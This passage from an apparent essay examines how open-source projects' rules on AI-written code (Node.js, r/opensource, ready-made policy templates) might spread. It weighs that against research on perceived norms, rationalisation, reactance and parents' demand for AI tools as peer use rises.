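Two of the routes can spread a rule without changing anyone's attitude to AI. Suppose the maintainer of a small music player has always disliked AI-written patches but felt awkward about refusing them. After seeing Zig's ban, she mentions it the next time she refuses one and copies a version of it into her own guidelines. A count of policies would now include another ban, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

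### What the Supreme Court's marriage ruling changed

The best evidence for signalling comes from a study of the US Supreme Court, a much more powerful institution than a software project. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) used an experiment and a repeated survey to study the Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage.

*Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with 1,673 people before the ruling. One group read an invented expert opinion that a favourable ruling was very likely, and the other read that it was very unlikely. People who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage and had more favourable attitudes towards it themselves.

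Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the Supreme Court's real decision on same-sex marriage. Just after the decision, people became more likely to believe that Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing. This change was still there weeks later, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Personal attitudes did not change. Separate data, from different people before and after the decision, showed the same pattern, so repeated questioning probably doesn't explain the result.

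Attitudes moved in the experiment but not in the survey, and the reason is unclear. One possible reason is that the experiment compared people who expected opposite rulings, whereas many people in the survey may have already expected the real ruling. The experiment also can't show whether the optimistic text raised support or the pessimistic one lowered it, and it tested the effect of a forecast rather than an actual ruling. Tankard's explanation for the survey result is that opinions are tied to other beliefs, such as religious ones, which keep them from changing.

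The average could also hide movements in opposite directions. Ofosu and colleagues found that antigay bias was already falling before legalisation and fell faster afterwards in states that passed their own laws (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2019, *Same-sex marriage legalization reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*). In states that never did, bias rose after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told McGill University (2019) that there was some evidence the laws had changed people's bias, but that the effect might go both ways. States whose residents were becoming more tolerant were presumably more likely to pass the laws.

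### Rulings that moved opinion the other way

*Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, a later study by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, challenged the idea that people simply take a ruling as a sign of what the public thinks. It examined the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion even though most Americans supported legal abortion.

The researchers had already surveyed people in April 2022 when a draft of the ruling unexpectedly leaked on May 2. They surveyed the same people again after the leak and three days after the final ruling in June, adding a fresh sample each time. Between the last two surveys, perceived norms moved away from the ruling. People's estimates of how much other Americans supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the group surveyed repeatedly and 2.0 points in the fresh samples. Personal support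 for legal abortion rose by 2.6 points in the fresh samples but did not clearly change in the group surveyed repeatedly.

Clark and colleagues think people were responding to the public reaction to the abortion ruling. News coverage cited 20 polls showing strong support for abortion rights, and Twitter users engaged heavily with such polls just after the ruling. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers could not randomly assign people to see the coverage. But it exposes a weakness in the marriage study. Clark and colleagues note that the 2015 ruling matched the trend in public opinion, so nobody can tell whether people learned from the Court or from everyone talking about the ruling.

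A ruling can provoke even people it doesn't bind. In the working paper *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) used Israeli survey data and found that news of the American same-sex marriage decision led to a backlash against homosexuality in Israel. In some ways, Israelis are a better comparison than Americans for outsiders who hear about a project's AI policy, because the ruling didn't apply to them. However, marriage matters far more to most people than software patches do.

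If these findings carry over to software, a ban on AI would be more likely to change what programmers think their colleagues believe than what they believe themselves. It could also backfire, because a programmer who learns of a ban through a hundred angry comments might reasonably conclude that most programmers accept AI.

### The Node.js petition

Node.js is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, mostly on servers. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of its technical steering committee, proposed adding a virtual file system, which lets programs load files directly from memory. The pull request was almost 19,000 lines long and still growing; heise online's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* later gave its length as over 21,000. Collina disclosed that he had built it with Claude Code over Christmas and said he had checked every line.

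Fedor Indutny, another long-standing contributor, responded with a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which asked the committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development. He had legal worries similar to those at QEMU, objected to how AI companies obtain their training data, and feared that fewer people would understand the core of Node.js. He also argued that reviewers should be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription. Yang and colleagues counted more than 80 developers supporting the petition, and its Change.org page later showed 167 signatures.

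In March Collina replied with *The DCO Debate* (2026) on his blog, Adventures in Nodeland. "The question is no longer if we should use AI", he wrote, but how to use it responsibly. In support, he cited the Linux kernel's policy, an analysis by Red Hat and legal advice obtained by the OpenJS Foundation, which oversees Node.js. He said that these three organisations were independent and had reached the same answer.

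Collina argues in favour of AI by citing other organisations' positions as a signal of what respected peers approve of. The signal is weaker than Collina suggests, because Red Hat sells AI products and the OpenJS Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, which also supports the Linux kernel. All three were also answering a legal question, whether a contributor can honestly sign for AI-assisted code, and a project could accept their answer and still not want the code.

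The petition started a debate. Node Weekly (2026), a newsletter, reported that commenters on Reddit mostly supported AI but opposed pull requests of more than 10,000 lines. By late May, members of Node.js (2026) were reviewing draft guidelines that allowed AI-assisted code but not messages written entirely by AI. One reviewer suggested adding that large pull requests must follow the project's policy on size, whether or not AI was used.

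Indutny had asked for a ban. The draft instead allowed what he wanted banned, but it addressed a complaint that supporters of AI shared. One might expect this if a public argument shows people where they agree. But 19,000 lines are exhausting to review whoever writes them, and the reviewer might have made the same suggestion even if nobody had signed anything.

### Ready-made policies

Anyone can copy a project's policy, but ai-policy.dev makes adopting one easier. A maintainer chooses one of its four policies, saves the text in the project's files and links to it from the contribution guidelines. The licence allows anyone to reuse the text.

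ai-policy.dev's *Human Responsible* (2026), which dates from September, shows how much a maintainer can adopt in one go. It promises not to ask what contributors do on their own machines, but requires them to write every message themselves and to explain their code line by line. It also settles questions a maintainer might not have considered. "Suspicion is enough" to close a contribution, and the maintainer need not give a reason. A project that pastes in the text also announces that it "is making deliberate choices about how it evolves", in words somebody else chose.

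Widespread copying of the policy would be unusually easy to trace. The policy ends with a link to ai-policy.dev, and projects normally keep a dated history of changes to their files, so a researcher could search for the link and see when each copy appeared. Some maintainers will delete the link or rewrite the text, which would make the count too low.

Even if maintainers copied the site's wording, that would be poor evidence that the site had turned anyone against AI. It offers both "AI Allowed" and "AI Disallowed", and a maintainer who visits it has presumably already decided to have a policy. The site could make written rules more common without making them stricter.

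SciActive (2026) offers projects a ready-made ban in several versions, some with exceptions for translations or for code that never reaches users. Projects that adopt it may display a "Seal of Human Authorship". They may add exceptions later and keep the seal, but a project that suspends the policy, even briefly, loses the seal for good. That rule could deter projects from changing their minds as QEMU did after eighteen months, but only if users come to value the seal.

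### The r/opensource ban

In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a general forum for open-source software on Reddit, stopped accepting posts about software that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". The forum's only power over a project is to deny it a place to find users, so the ban puts more pressure on a new, unknown project than on an established one like Linux.

*r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) describes other rules that came with the ban. A project must be at least a year old and have roughly three or more contributors. Because the moderators could not tell AI-written text from AI-translated text, they told non-English speakers to "find a different community". They would also permanently ban anyone who tried to post and then asked for an exception. They estimated that they were getting 20 such requests a day.

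Much of the criticism was about these extra rules. One user had maintained a package alone for nine years, without AI, and could no longer post about it. Another moderator objected to the language rule and said they had learned of the changes from notifications. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban now covered the Linux kernel, since Torvalds uses AI. Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, conceded there was "no 'objective' way" to apply them. Within days, Smith (2026) contrasted the forum with Linux in *Reddit’s r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*.

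The ban could have made refusal more respectable, because a large forum had said openly what some of its members presumably thought. But anyone citing the ban would also have to defend how it treated solo developers and people who write poor English. Godot's policy is much easier to cite because it explains its reasons and permits machine translation.

Outsiders also probably did not take the ban as a sign of what open-source developers think, since even the moderators disagreed. But the marriage ruling was decided by five votes to four, and Americans still took it as a sign of public opinion. A survey of programmers before and after the announcement could have settled the matter. The announcement surprised one of the forum's moderators, so its timing would have been nearly as useful for such a survey as that of the *Dobbs* leak.

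### Influence or a common cause

Projects may adopt similar rules because they have similar problems. Suppose every maintainer restricts AI after receiving twenty bad AI-written pull requests in a month. When a new coding tool becomes popular, dozens of projects reach that number in the same spring and write rules within weeks of each other. They seem to be copying one another, although none has read another's policy.

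The dates of real policies could reflect either imitation or better coding tools reaching everyone at once. In Yang and colleagues' sample, half the repositories with a known adoption date had policies by about November 2025, when the oldest policies were only a few years old. Dates are just as ambiguous when rules loosen. QEMU and Libreboot both relaxed their bans in late 2026, and they may have been influenced by each other or by improvements in the models.

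Even a close match between two projects may not mean that one influenced the other. In May 2026, the Node.js draft warned that companies could exploit brand names in the change history for "profit-driven marketing". Two months later, Brauner complained about "free advertising" in the Linux kernel. He may have seen the Node.js discussion, or the AI product names accumulating in the kernel's own history could have been enough to give him the idea.

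Citations are better evidence because they show that one project's members knew of another's rule. Yang and colleagues found 30 of their projects by following links, which is evidence that maintainers read each other's policies, though a sample built this way can't show how common such links are. People also look for precedents after they have made up their minds. Collina, for example, had finished his 19,000 lines before he cited Linux and Red Hat to defend them.

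To separate influence from a common cause, a researcher would need three things:

- the dates on which each project adopted its rule, learned of other projects' rules and began to receive many AI-written submissions
- the citations, copied passages and shared maintainers that connect projects
- a comparison group of projects that received just as many AI-written submissions but had no such connection

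Suppose a well-known project bans AI, and a researcher compares 100 projects that share a maintainer with it and 100 similar projects that don't. Both groups receive equal numbers of AI-written pull requests. Before the ban, 5% of each group restricts AI. A year later, 20% of the connected projects do, and 14% of the others. (All these figures are invented.) The estimate of influence is the difference between the two increases:

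(20 − 5) − (14 − 5) = 6 percentage points

Without the comparison group, the researcher might have attributed the whole 15-point increase to the ban. But there was also a nine-point increase among projects with no connection to the ban, so the flood of submissions is a better explanation for that part of the rise.

Even the 6-point estimate could be wrong. People who work on the same projects tend to have similar opinions, so the connected maintainers might have turned against AI without the ban. The unconnected ones might also have read about the ban in the news, which would make the estimate too low. Random assignment would deal with the first problem. A researcher could show some maintainers a real project's ban and others a policy on an unrelated subject, then ask what they think of AI, what they think other maintainers approve of, and whether they would restrict it. Checking their projects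 a year later would show whether any of them had restricted it.

No study of AI policies seems to have all of this. Yang and colleagues have dates and links, but they included only projects with rules and did not set out to test cause and effect. Hora and Robbes also looked at projects without a policy, which gives them a partial comparison group, but they did not trace who had read whose rules.

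### Whether the public hears about it

A policy in a project's files can't influence people who never hear of it. Many people use websites that run on Node.js without knowing that it exists, let alone that its contributors argued about AI. The German technology site heise online covered the dispute, and publications for security specialists and software engineers covered the r/opensource ban. That is wide coverage within the trade, but it is little evidence that anyone else heard about either one. Anyone can use Change.org, and the 167 signatures there are too few to suggest a popular movement.

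People who hear about a decision may absorb only the part that journalists emphasise. Clark and colleagues found that American television mentioned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that the Court was about to overturn, 36.5 times for every mention of *Dobbs*. In their fresh samples, support for overturning *Roe* rose by 6.4 points after the leak, but support for upholding the state law at issue in *Dobbs* rose by only 3.3. If news coverage can overshadow parts of such a prominent Supreme Court case, an organisation's AI_POLICY.md file has little chance of reaching the public directly.

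A software project's rules on AI could influence people outside the project through programmers, who might bring its habits to their jobs and object when a manager demands more AI use. Journalists might also cite a ban as evidence that experts distrust AI. Both are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that such rules have changed the public's view of AI.

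## How people respond when told that a change is certain

Psychologists have found two reactions to learning that a change is certain. A driver who learns that the speed limit on her road will definitely drop next month might decide that slower traffic is a good idea after all, or she might get angry and care more about driving fast than she ever did. These reactions lead to opposite predictions about how people respond when told that AI is inevitable.

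### Rationalisation, reactance and the bandwagon effect

Rationalisation means judging a situation more favourably because it seems unavoidable. Reactance means valuing a freedom more, and resisting harder, because it is under threat. In an early reactance experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

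Telling an illustrator that every studio will soon use image generators could improve or worsen her attitude to them. She may rationalise the change and start to notice how much time the software saves on backgrounds, or she may react against it, valuing drawing by hand more than before and thinking even less of the software.

People can also come to like something because they think it is popular, an effect called the bandwagon effect. A student who has never thought about image generators might start to like them because his friends do. He needs no personal stake, and having no opinion probably makes him easier to sway. The illustrator's rationalisation depends on her having something to lose, because people don't need to console themselves about outcomes they don't care about. A poll that showed only a rise in approval could not separate the two effects, so a researcher would have to find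 out whether the people who changed their minds were those with a stake.

### The Bush–Gore election and a tuition bill

In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Every version of the survey cited a group of experts with a superb record of predicting elections, but the predictions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them on a nine-point scale.

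Republicans rated a Gore presidency more favourably when the experts expected him to win, and a Bush presidency less favourably when they expected Bush to lose. Democrats also rated Gore less favourably as his chances fell. They rated Bush more favourably as his chances rose, but this shift was weaker and just missed statistical significance. The 88 independents and undecided people showed no significant shift on either candidate.

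Kay and colleagues think the partisans shifted because they were preparing themselves for a result they cared about. People who did not care about the result would have had no reason to change how they felt about it. A bandwagon effect, by contrast, should have moved the independents and undecided people most, because they had no party loyalty to stop them from following the crowd.

The election study had two weaknesses. People who read that Gore will probably win also learn that most voters prefer him, and partisans differ from independents in many ways besides how much they care. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 203 Stanford students each read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either very large or small, and either a rise or a cut. Students could not infer from the trustees' estimate what other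 students wanted, and the researchers controlled which students had a large stake.

Students rated a large change in fees, whether a rise or a cut, as more desirable when it was more likely. A large rise seemed less bad to them at a likelihood of 80% than at 20%, but they still did not want higher fees and always rated cuts above rises. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings.

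Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the students' stake only by varying the size of the change, so something else about large changes could explain the result. The students may also not have fully believed the odds, which were presented as an official estimate from the trustees. A separate group of 183 students read the same statements and rated how likely the change was on a nine-point scale. Their average ratings were 4.3 for the 20% version, 4.6 for the 50% version and 6.0 for the 80% version, a much smaller difference than the stated odds would suggest.

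### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

People sometimes protest against changes that seem likely. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction that is complete, certain and permanent, but react against one that they might still escape. They noticed that most research on rationalisation had used events that had already happened or definitely would, while people in research on reactance usually had a way out. For example, someone who couldn't have a record as a gift could still buy it.

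In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

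The table below compares each group's attitude to lower limits with the control group's. It gives the standardised regression coefficients that Laurin and colleagues reported, and the same differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. The conversion divides each coefficient by √(⅓ × ⅔), or about 0.47, assuming three groups of equal size. The *p*-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the message had no effect.

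| Drivers | What they read | Coefficient | Approximate shift in standard deviations | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Law is certain | 0.26 | +0.55 | .04 |
| All | Law still needs a vote | −0.18 | −0.38 | .06 |
| Frequent | Law is certain | 0.41 | +0.87 | .02 |
| Frequent | Law still needs a vote | −0.40 | −0.85 | .02 |

People became more accepting of the law when told it was certain, but more resistant when told it was nearly certain because officials still had to vote. The messages were otherwise the same. As in the tuition study, the effect came from people with a stake in the change. Students who rarely drove showed no significant shift either way.

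These effects are large, but each group had about 25 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. When a small experiment detects an effect, its estimate therefore tends to be too large.

The second experiment, with 258 residents of the United States, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. Some read that the ban was certain. Others read that there was either a "quite small" or a "reasonable" chance that officials would vote it down, and a control group read only about the dangers. Half the participants read about the United States and half about India.

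Laurin and colleagues included India to rule out a simpler explanation. Someone who reads that a law is definitely coming may infer that nobody objected to it and that it must be sensible, while someone who reads about a pending vote may infer that there are good arguments against it. People could draw these conclusions without needing to feel better about losing a freedom. An American could also draw them about an Indian law, even though it would not affect her own driving. If inference were the whole explanation, the Indian versions should have changed attitudes too.

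Americans who read that a ban on using a phone while driving was certain to take effect in the United States cared less about being able to do so than those who read the same about India. When the ban could still fail, those who read about the American ban cared more, even if its chance of failing was quite small. In the control group, the country made no difference. The interaction between certainty and country explained about 9% of the variation in ratings left after accounting for each factor separately.

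The comparison makes simple inference a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an American might think that Indian officials know little about American roads and so learn less from their decision.

The 2012 result also conflicts with the tuition study, in which students were already more accepting of a large fee rise when told it was 80% likely. This may be because the trustees gave students no way to act on the fees, whereas opponents can still hope to win a pending vote. Every group in the tuition study read about a change in fees, so the study can't show whether students at 80% were more accepting than they would have been without any announcement.

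### When the change takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested whether people rationalise more once a change they have been expecting becomes real. Laurin surveyed people before and after three events. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports the sample sizes.

| Event | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles | 29 the day before and 50 the following week | Attitudes to the ban were more positive afterwards |
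| Ontario's ban on smoking on restaurant patios and in public parks | 127 smokers two days before and 121 two days after | Smokers surveyed afterwards played down how much they used to smoke in those places |
| Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 | 621 Americans in December, in mid-January and just after the inauguration | People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as to become more negative |

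The bottle study was very small and recruited people through a Facebook page. The Ontario study measured memory rather than approval. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, all the smokers had reported their habits in an earlier survey, and only those questioned after the ban remembered smoking less in the banned places than they had said then. A smoker who believes she hardly ever smoked on patios can tell herself that the ban barely affects her. That fits rationalisation, but she might still oppose the ban.

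The study of Trump's inauguration is the strongest, because it surveyed the same people repeatedly. They might have warmed to Trump because he did better than they expected, but the shift also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and disapproved of his performance at the inauguration. However, counting how many people became more or less favorable to him doesn't show how much their views changed.

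Laurin concluded that polls taken before a policy takes effect will overestimate later opposition to it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) support this prediction but explain it differently in a much larger project, *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They found stronger reactance to planned policies than to policies already in force, using survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. They argue that people focus on what they will personally lose in the transition before a policy starts, and think less about these losses afterwards.

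On this account, opposition can fade without people rationalising the change. A smoker may stop thinking about the ban once she is used to stepping outside. So even if opposition reliably fades after a rule takes effect, that is weak evidence of rationalisation.

### Replications and results that don't fit

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments, but several studies have tested similar ideas. Schade and Baum (2007), in *Reactance or acceptance*, varied how likely a motorway toll seemed to 140 German drivers. Drivers who were more convinced the toll was coming viewed it more positively, which supports rationalisation.

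Students at the University of Salzburg did not follow the 2012 pattern. In *Turning Restriction Into Change* (2019), Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues told 109 of them about a programme of mostly environmental chores, such as collecting litter. They described the programme as voluntary, compulsory for a six-month trial, or simply compulsory. If uncertainty provokes reactance, the trial should have annoyed students most. Neither compulsory version produced significantly more reactance than the voluntary one, and neither changed the average rating of the chores.

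The average combined two opposite responses. Students who cared about the environment rated the chores more highly when they were compulsory, and students who cared less rated them lower. The students had also watched a film about ocean pollution before giving their ratings, so the experiment did not test the 2012 idea in isolation. In a second experiment, with 65 students, a compulsory programme provoked more reactance, but the students did not rate the chores significantly lower on average.

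Stockholm's congestion charge is harder to explain with the theory. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how attitudes worsened between the decision to introduce the charge and its start in January 2006, then improved. About two-thirds of people had opposed it, but by 2011 around 70% supported it. The charge began as a trial, with a referendum due in September 2006, so it was not certain to stay when opinion started to improve. Attitudes also shifted more among people the charge did not affect, whereas in the experiments only people with a stake changed their views.

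Stockholm's residents had other reasons to change their minds. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about 22%, and the share of newspaper articles in favour of the congestion charge rose from 3% to 42%. Eliasson found that self-interest and beliefs about how well the charge worked explained only a small part of the change in attitudes. He thinks it helped that the public debate moved from moral arguments about cars to practical ones about traffic and revenue. More than half of those who became more favourable during the trial said they had not changed their minds.

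The Association for Psychological Science had used Laurin's findings to suggest that drivers would probably view New York City's congestion charge more favorably once it began. Support did not jump immediately. Soon after the start, a poll published by the Partnership for New York City found 27% support across the state, compared with 29% in a Siena College poll the previous December. By May 2025, 39% of voters supported the charge and 41% opposed it, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025). The slow rise looks more like people getting used to the charge, or seeing its benefits, than an adjustment on the day it began.

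Health policy also gives mixed support. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, a systematic review, found that rules generally became more acceptable after governments introduced them, although support for some alcohol controls declined over time. Support for smoking bans rose more among smokers than among others, as one would expect if a personal stake matters. However, *Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK* found that when Britain banned flavoured cigarettes, approval rose most among ex-smokers, who had no cigarettes to give up but may have welcomed help in avoiding a relapse.

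Kay and colleagues also drew on cognitive dissonance theory, which is in some doubt. It holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce conflict with their own behaviour. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments, in which people argue for a view they don't hold. That failure weakens the theoretical case for rationalisation, but participants in the election and tuition studies did not have to argue for anything.

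### What these studies predict about AI

None of the experiments above mentioned AI, so any prediction about it is an inference. Consider the illustrator again:

1. She hears that image generators will certainly take over her kind of work, and she believes it. Because she cares about the outcome and can't prevent it, she starts to look for its advantages.
2. She then hears that the change is only almost certain. Now she has a freedom to defend, so her opinion of the software may get worse.
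3. A visible refusal, such as a software project's ban on AI-generated code, could make the change seem less than certain and so weaken her acceptance.

The 2002 and 2012 studies differ on how far her attitude would fall after a visible refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she rates image generators at 3 out of 7 before hearing any forecast, and at 4 once she thinks they are certain to take over. If acceptance rises steadily with likelihood, as in the tuition study, the small doubt raised by the refusal might lower her rating to 3.8. If any chance of escape triggers reactance, as in the 2012 experiments, her rating might fall to 2. Either way, the refusal weakens her acceptance, but only the 2012 experiments suggest that it would leave her more hostile than she was before the forecast.

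The step about visible refusals has the least evidence. Participants in the 2012 experiments read about a pending vote, not about other people who had refused. Laurin and colleagues came closer when they discussed the uprisings in the Middle East and speculated that citizens who see similar regimes fall may stop rationalising their own government and begin to resist it. But a revolution is a much larger event than a project's rule on patches.

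A refusal may also have to be close to people's own lives to influence them. The Indian phone ban did not noticeably change Americans' attitudes, and a ban on AI in a game engine may seem just as remote to a call centre worker. The game engine ban would probably mean more to a programmer whose employer has just told her that everyone in her profession uses AI.

An executive's claim of certainty is also much less convincing than a law already passed. If people hear "AI is inevitable" and conclude that it is only very likely, the 2012 experiments suggest that the claim could provoke resistance even without a refusal. A careful forecaster who admits a small chance of being wrong might provoke more resistance than a reckless one who admits none, provided people believe the reckless one.

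The studies also mostly concern laws, elections and fees, which people can't decline. A chatbot that anyone can ignore doesn't obviously take away any freedom. The studies are more relevant when an employer makes AI compulsory or a vendor stops selling the version without it. Advertising may also threaten people's sense of freedom. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026), a study of green products, notes that researchers have used reactance to explain how consumers respond to pushy sales recommendations. That makes resistance to AI marketing plausible, but doesn't show that shoppers rationalise a product because its maker calls it inevitable.

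AI in general also has no single start date comparable to an inauguration. When an office replaces its software on a set day, employees have a definite change to adjust to, and a researcher could survey them shortly before and after it. A forecast that AI will transform work over the next decade may leave people waiting for a change that never seems to have fully arrived. They could spend years in the period when, according to Granulo and colleagues, people are most aware of what they are about to lose.

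People's attitudes toward a technology can differ from their use of it, so only experiments with AI itself can show whether telling the illustrator that AI is inevitable changes her opinion of image generators, her use of them, or only what she thinks other illustrators accept.

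## Experiments on peer use and compulsory use of AI

Unlike the claim that AI is inevitable, "everyone is already using it" is about the present, so people can check it. It refers to a descriptive norm, meaning what people commonly do. It could be true even if most users disliked AI or all of them gave it up next year.

A father who hears that most of his son's classmates use a chatbot might conclude that it is good. Or he might think it is bad for them but worry that his son will fall behind. Surveys can't easily separate these reactions, or even show that other people's use comes first, a problem with the college survey in *Generative AI in Higher Education*. An experiment can vary what people believe about others' use and measure what they do.

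### What parents would pay as more teenagers use AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, ran experiments on peer use and compulsory use of AI with parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. PNAS later published the work as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*. The two main experiments ran in spring 2025. The first had 993 parents in the United States, and the second had 999 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

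The parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. People often answer such questions carelessly, so the researchers gave the parents a reason to be honest. One parent in every 100 would win either the subscription or a randomly drawn amount of cash. If the winner's stated price was higher than the cash amount, they would get the subscription. Otherwise they would get the cash.

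Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to a mother. If she says $40 and the bonus turns out to be $30, she gets the subscription even though she would prefer the money. If she says $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets the money even though she would prefer the subscription. She avoids both mistakes by saying $25. Only about half of the parents passed a question that checked whether they understood this rule. The others could not continue, so the results may not apply to parents in general.

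Each parent gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told the parents that the scenario closest to the real figure would count.

In the first experiment, the average price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer use, or $10.98 from 20% to 80%. The average price in the control group was $22.88 across the four scenarios, whose midpoint is 50% peer use. The straight line through the results therefore runs from about $17.39 at 20% to $28.37 at 80%, a rise of 63%.

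The second experiment gave almost the same figure, $1.78 per ten points. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from one of the researchers' institutes, reports the $1.83 as if it covered all three countries, but it comes only from the American parents.

Even when 80% of other teenagers used AI, the average parent offered less than half the subscription's normal price. A parent whose limit rises from $17 to $28 still won't pay the full $60, though she might subscribe at a discount. The experiment therefore shows that peer use increases demand, but not how many more families would subscribe.

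The parents also saw all four scenarios together, and as they typed four prices next to four rising percentages, they might have felt that the prices ought to rise too. The chance of a real prize should have discouraged them from answering this way, since they thought each scenario was reasonably likely to be the one that counted.

### Peer pressure, quality and risk

Bursztyn and colleagues then tested whether peer use had made parents think better of AI. In a third experiment, parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used it. In a fourth, they read real survey results showing that about 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used it, depending on which sample the researchers quoted. The main experiments also tested a warning about AI's risks. The table gives the average effect of each change with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible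 with the data.

| What the researchers changed | Parents | What they measured | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer use, 20% to 80% | 993 | Price offered | +$10.98 | $10.02 to $12.00 |
| Peer use, 20% or 80% (imagined) | 200 | Preferring that no student could use AI | +2.2 points | −11.4 to 15.9 |
| Peer use, 40% or 80% (survey results) | 674 | Preferring that no student could use AI | −2.8 points | −10.0 to 4.5 |
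| Peer use, 40% or 80% (survey results) | 674 | Rating of Claude Pro's quality, out of 10 | +0.18 | −0.19 to 0.55 |
| Warning added to a message about benefits | 993 | Price offered | −$0.36 | −$2.55 to $1.83 |
| Warning added to a message about benefits | 993 | Preferring that no student could use AI | +13.2 points | 7.0 to 19.4 |
| Warning alone | 999 | Price offered | −$4.22 | −$6.30 to −$2.13 |

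Peer use did not significantly change parents' rating of the product or their support for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents were mainly responding to social pressure, not learning from others that AI was good. This is plausible, but the fourth experiment was a weak test of it. Parents who read a figure of 80% later estimated teenage use only 15 points higher than parents who read 40%, whereas the main experiment varied teenage use by 60 points. An effect on perceived quality could therefore have been too small to detect. These parents also didn't say what they would pay, so learning about quality could still explain part of the $11.

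In the first main experiment, every parent read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while people are using it. Half also read about a field experiment in which high-school students with access to GPT scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. These parents went from expecting AI to improve students' thinking skills to expecting it to harm those skills. They offered only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 57% of them said they would prefer no student to be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

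According to the published summary, the warning had "little effect on individual demand". That is true of the first experiment but less so of the second, in which nobody read about the benefits. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the average price by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. It also weakened the effect of peer use, so that ten more points of use added about $1.41 to the price instead of $2.09. The first experiment is probably closer to ordinary life, because most parents who hear about AI's risks have also heard that it can help with schoolwork.

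### Why parents might buy what they want to ban

A parent can pay more for AI while wanting schools to ban it because she can decide only for her own child. Suppose, using invented figures, that a subscription costs $20 and a mother thinks using it would do $20 worth of long-term harm to her daughter's skills. If her daughter were the only one in class with AI, her better marks would be worth $30. If everyone else had AI and her daughter didn't, falling behind would do her $50 worth of harm. If everyone had it, her daughter would be level with the others again.

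When nobody else uses AI, buying it leaves the mother $10 worse off (30 − 20 − 20), so she doesn't. When everyone else uses it, she loses $40 by buying it and $50 by refusing, so she buys it. She would still prefer a ban, because she would then lose nothing. Telling her that everyone already uses AI could therefore help make it true, just as the forecasts of a race between AI companies could help cause one.

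If she then reads a warning and raises her estimate of the harm to $25, she still buys the subscription, because she would lose $45 with it and $50 without it. A ban is now worth $45 to her instead of $40, which matches the rise in support for a ban. However, the most she would pay for the subscription should also fall by $5, from $30 to $25, and in the first experiment parents' prices barely changed.

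Bursztyn and colleagues' model allows for this. They assume that a child's skills are worth more when classmates are skilled too, so if AI weakens the whole class's skills, a parent loses less by letting her own child's skills slip. That could cancel out the effect of the warning, but the experiments did not test whether it did. The parents may instead have been thinking of the benefits they had just read about, which would also explain why the warning worked better alone.

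The researchers also asked 458 parents in the first experiment why they let their teenager use AI when they would prefer that no student could use it. About 20% gave answers about social pressure, such as not wanting their child to fall behind. This was the most common type of answer, and Bursztyn and colleagues think the true share is higher because many people didn't explain themselves. But other parents said they couldn't control what their child did, or that they allowed AI only for hobbies, which is consistent with wanting it kept out of school.

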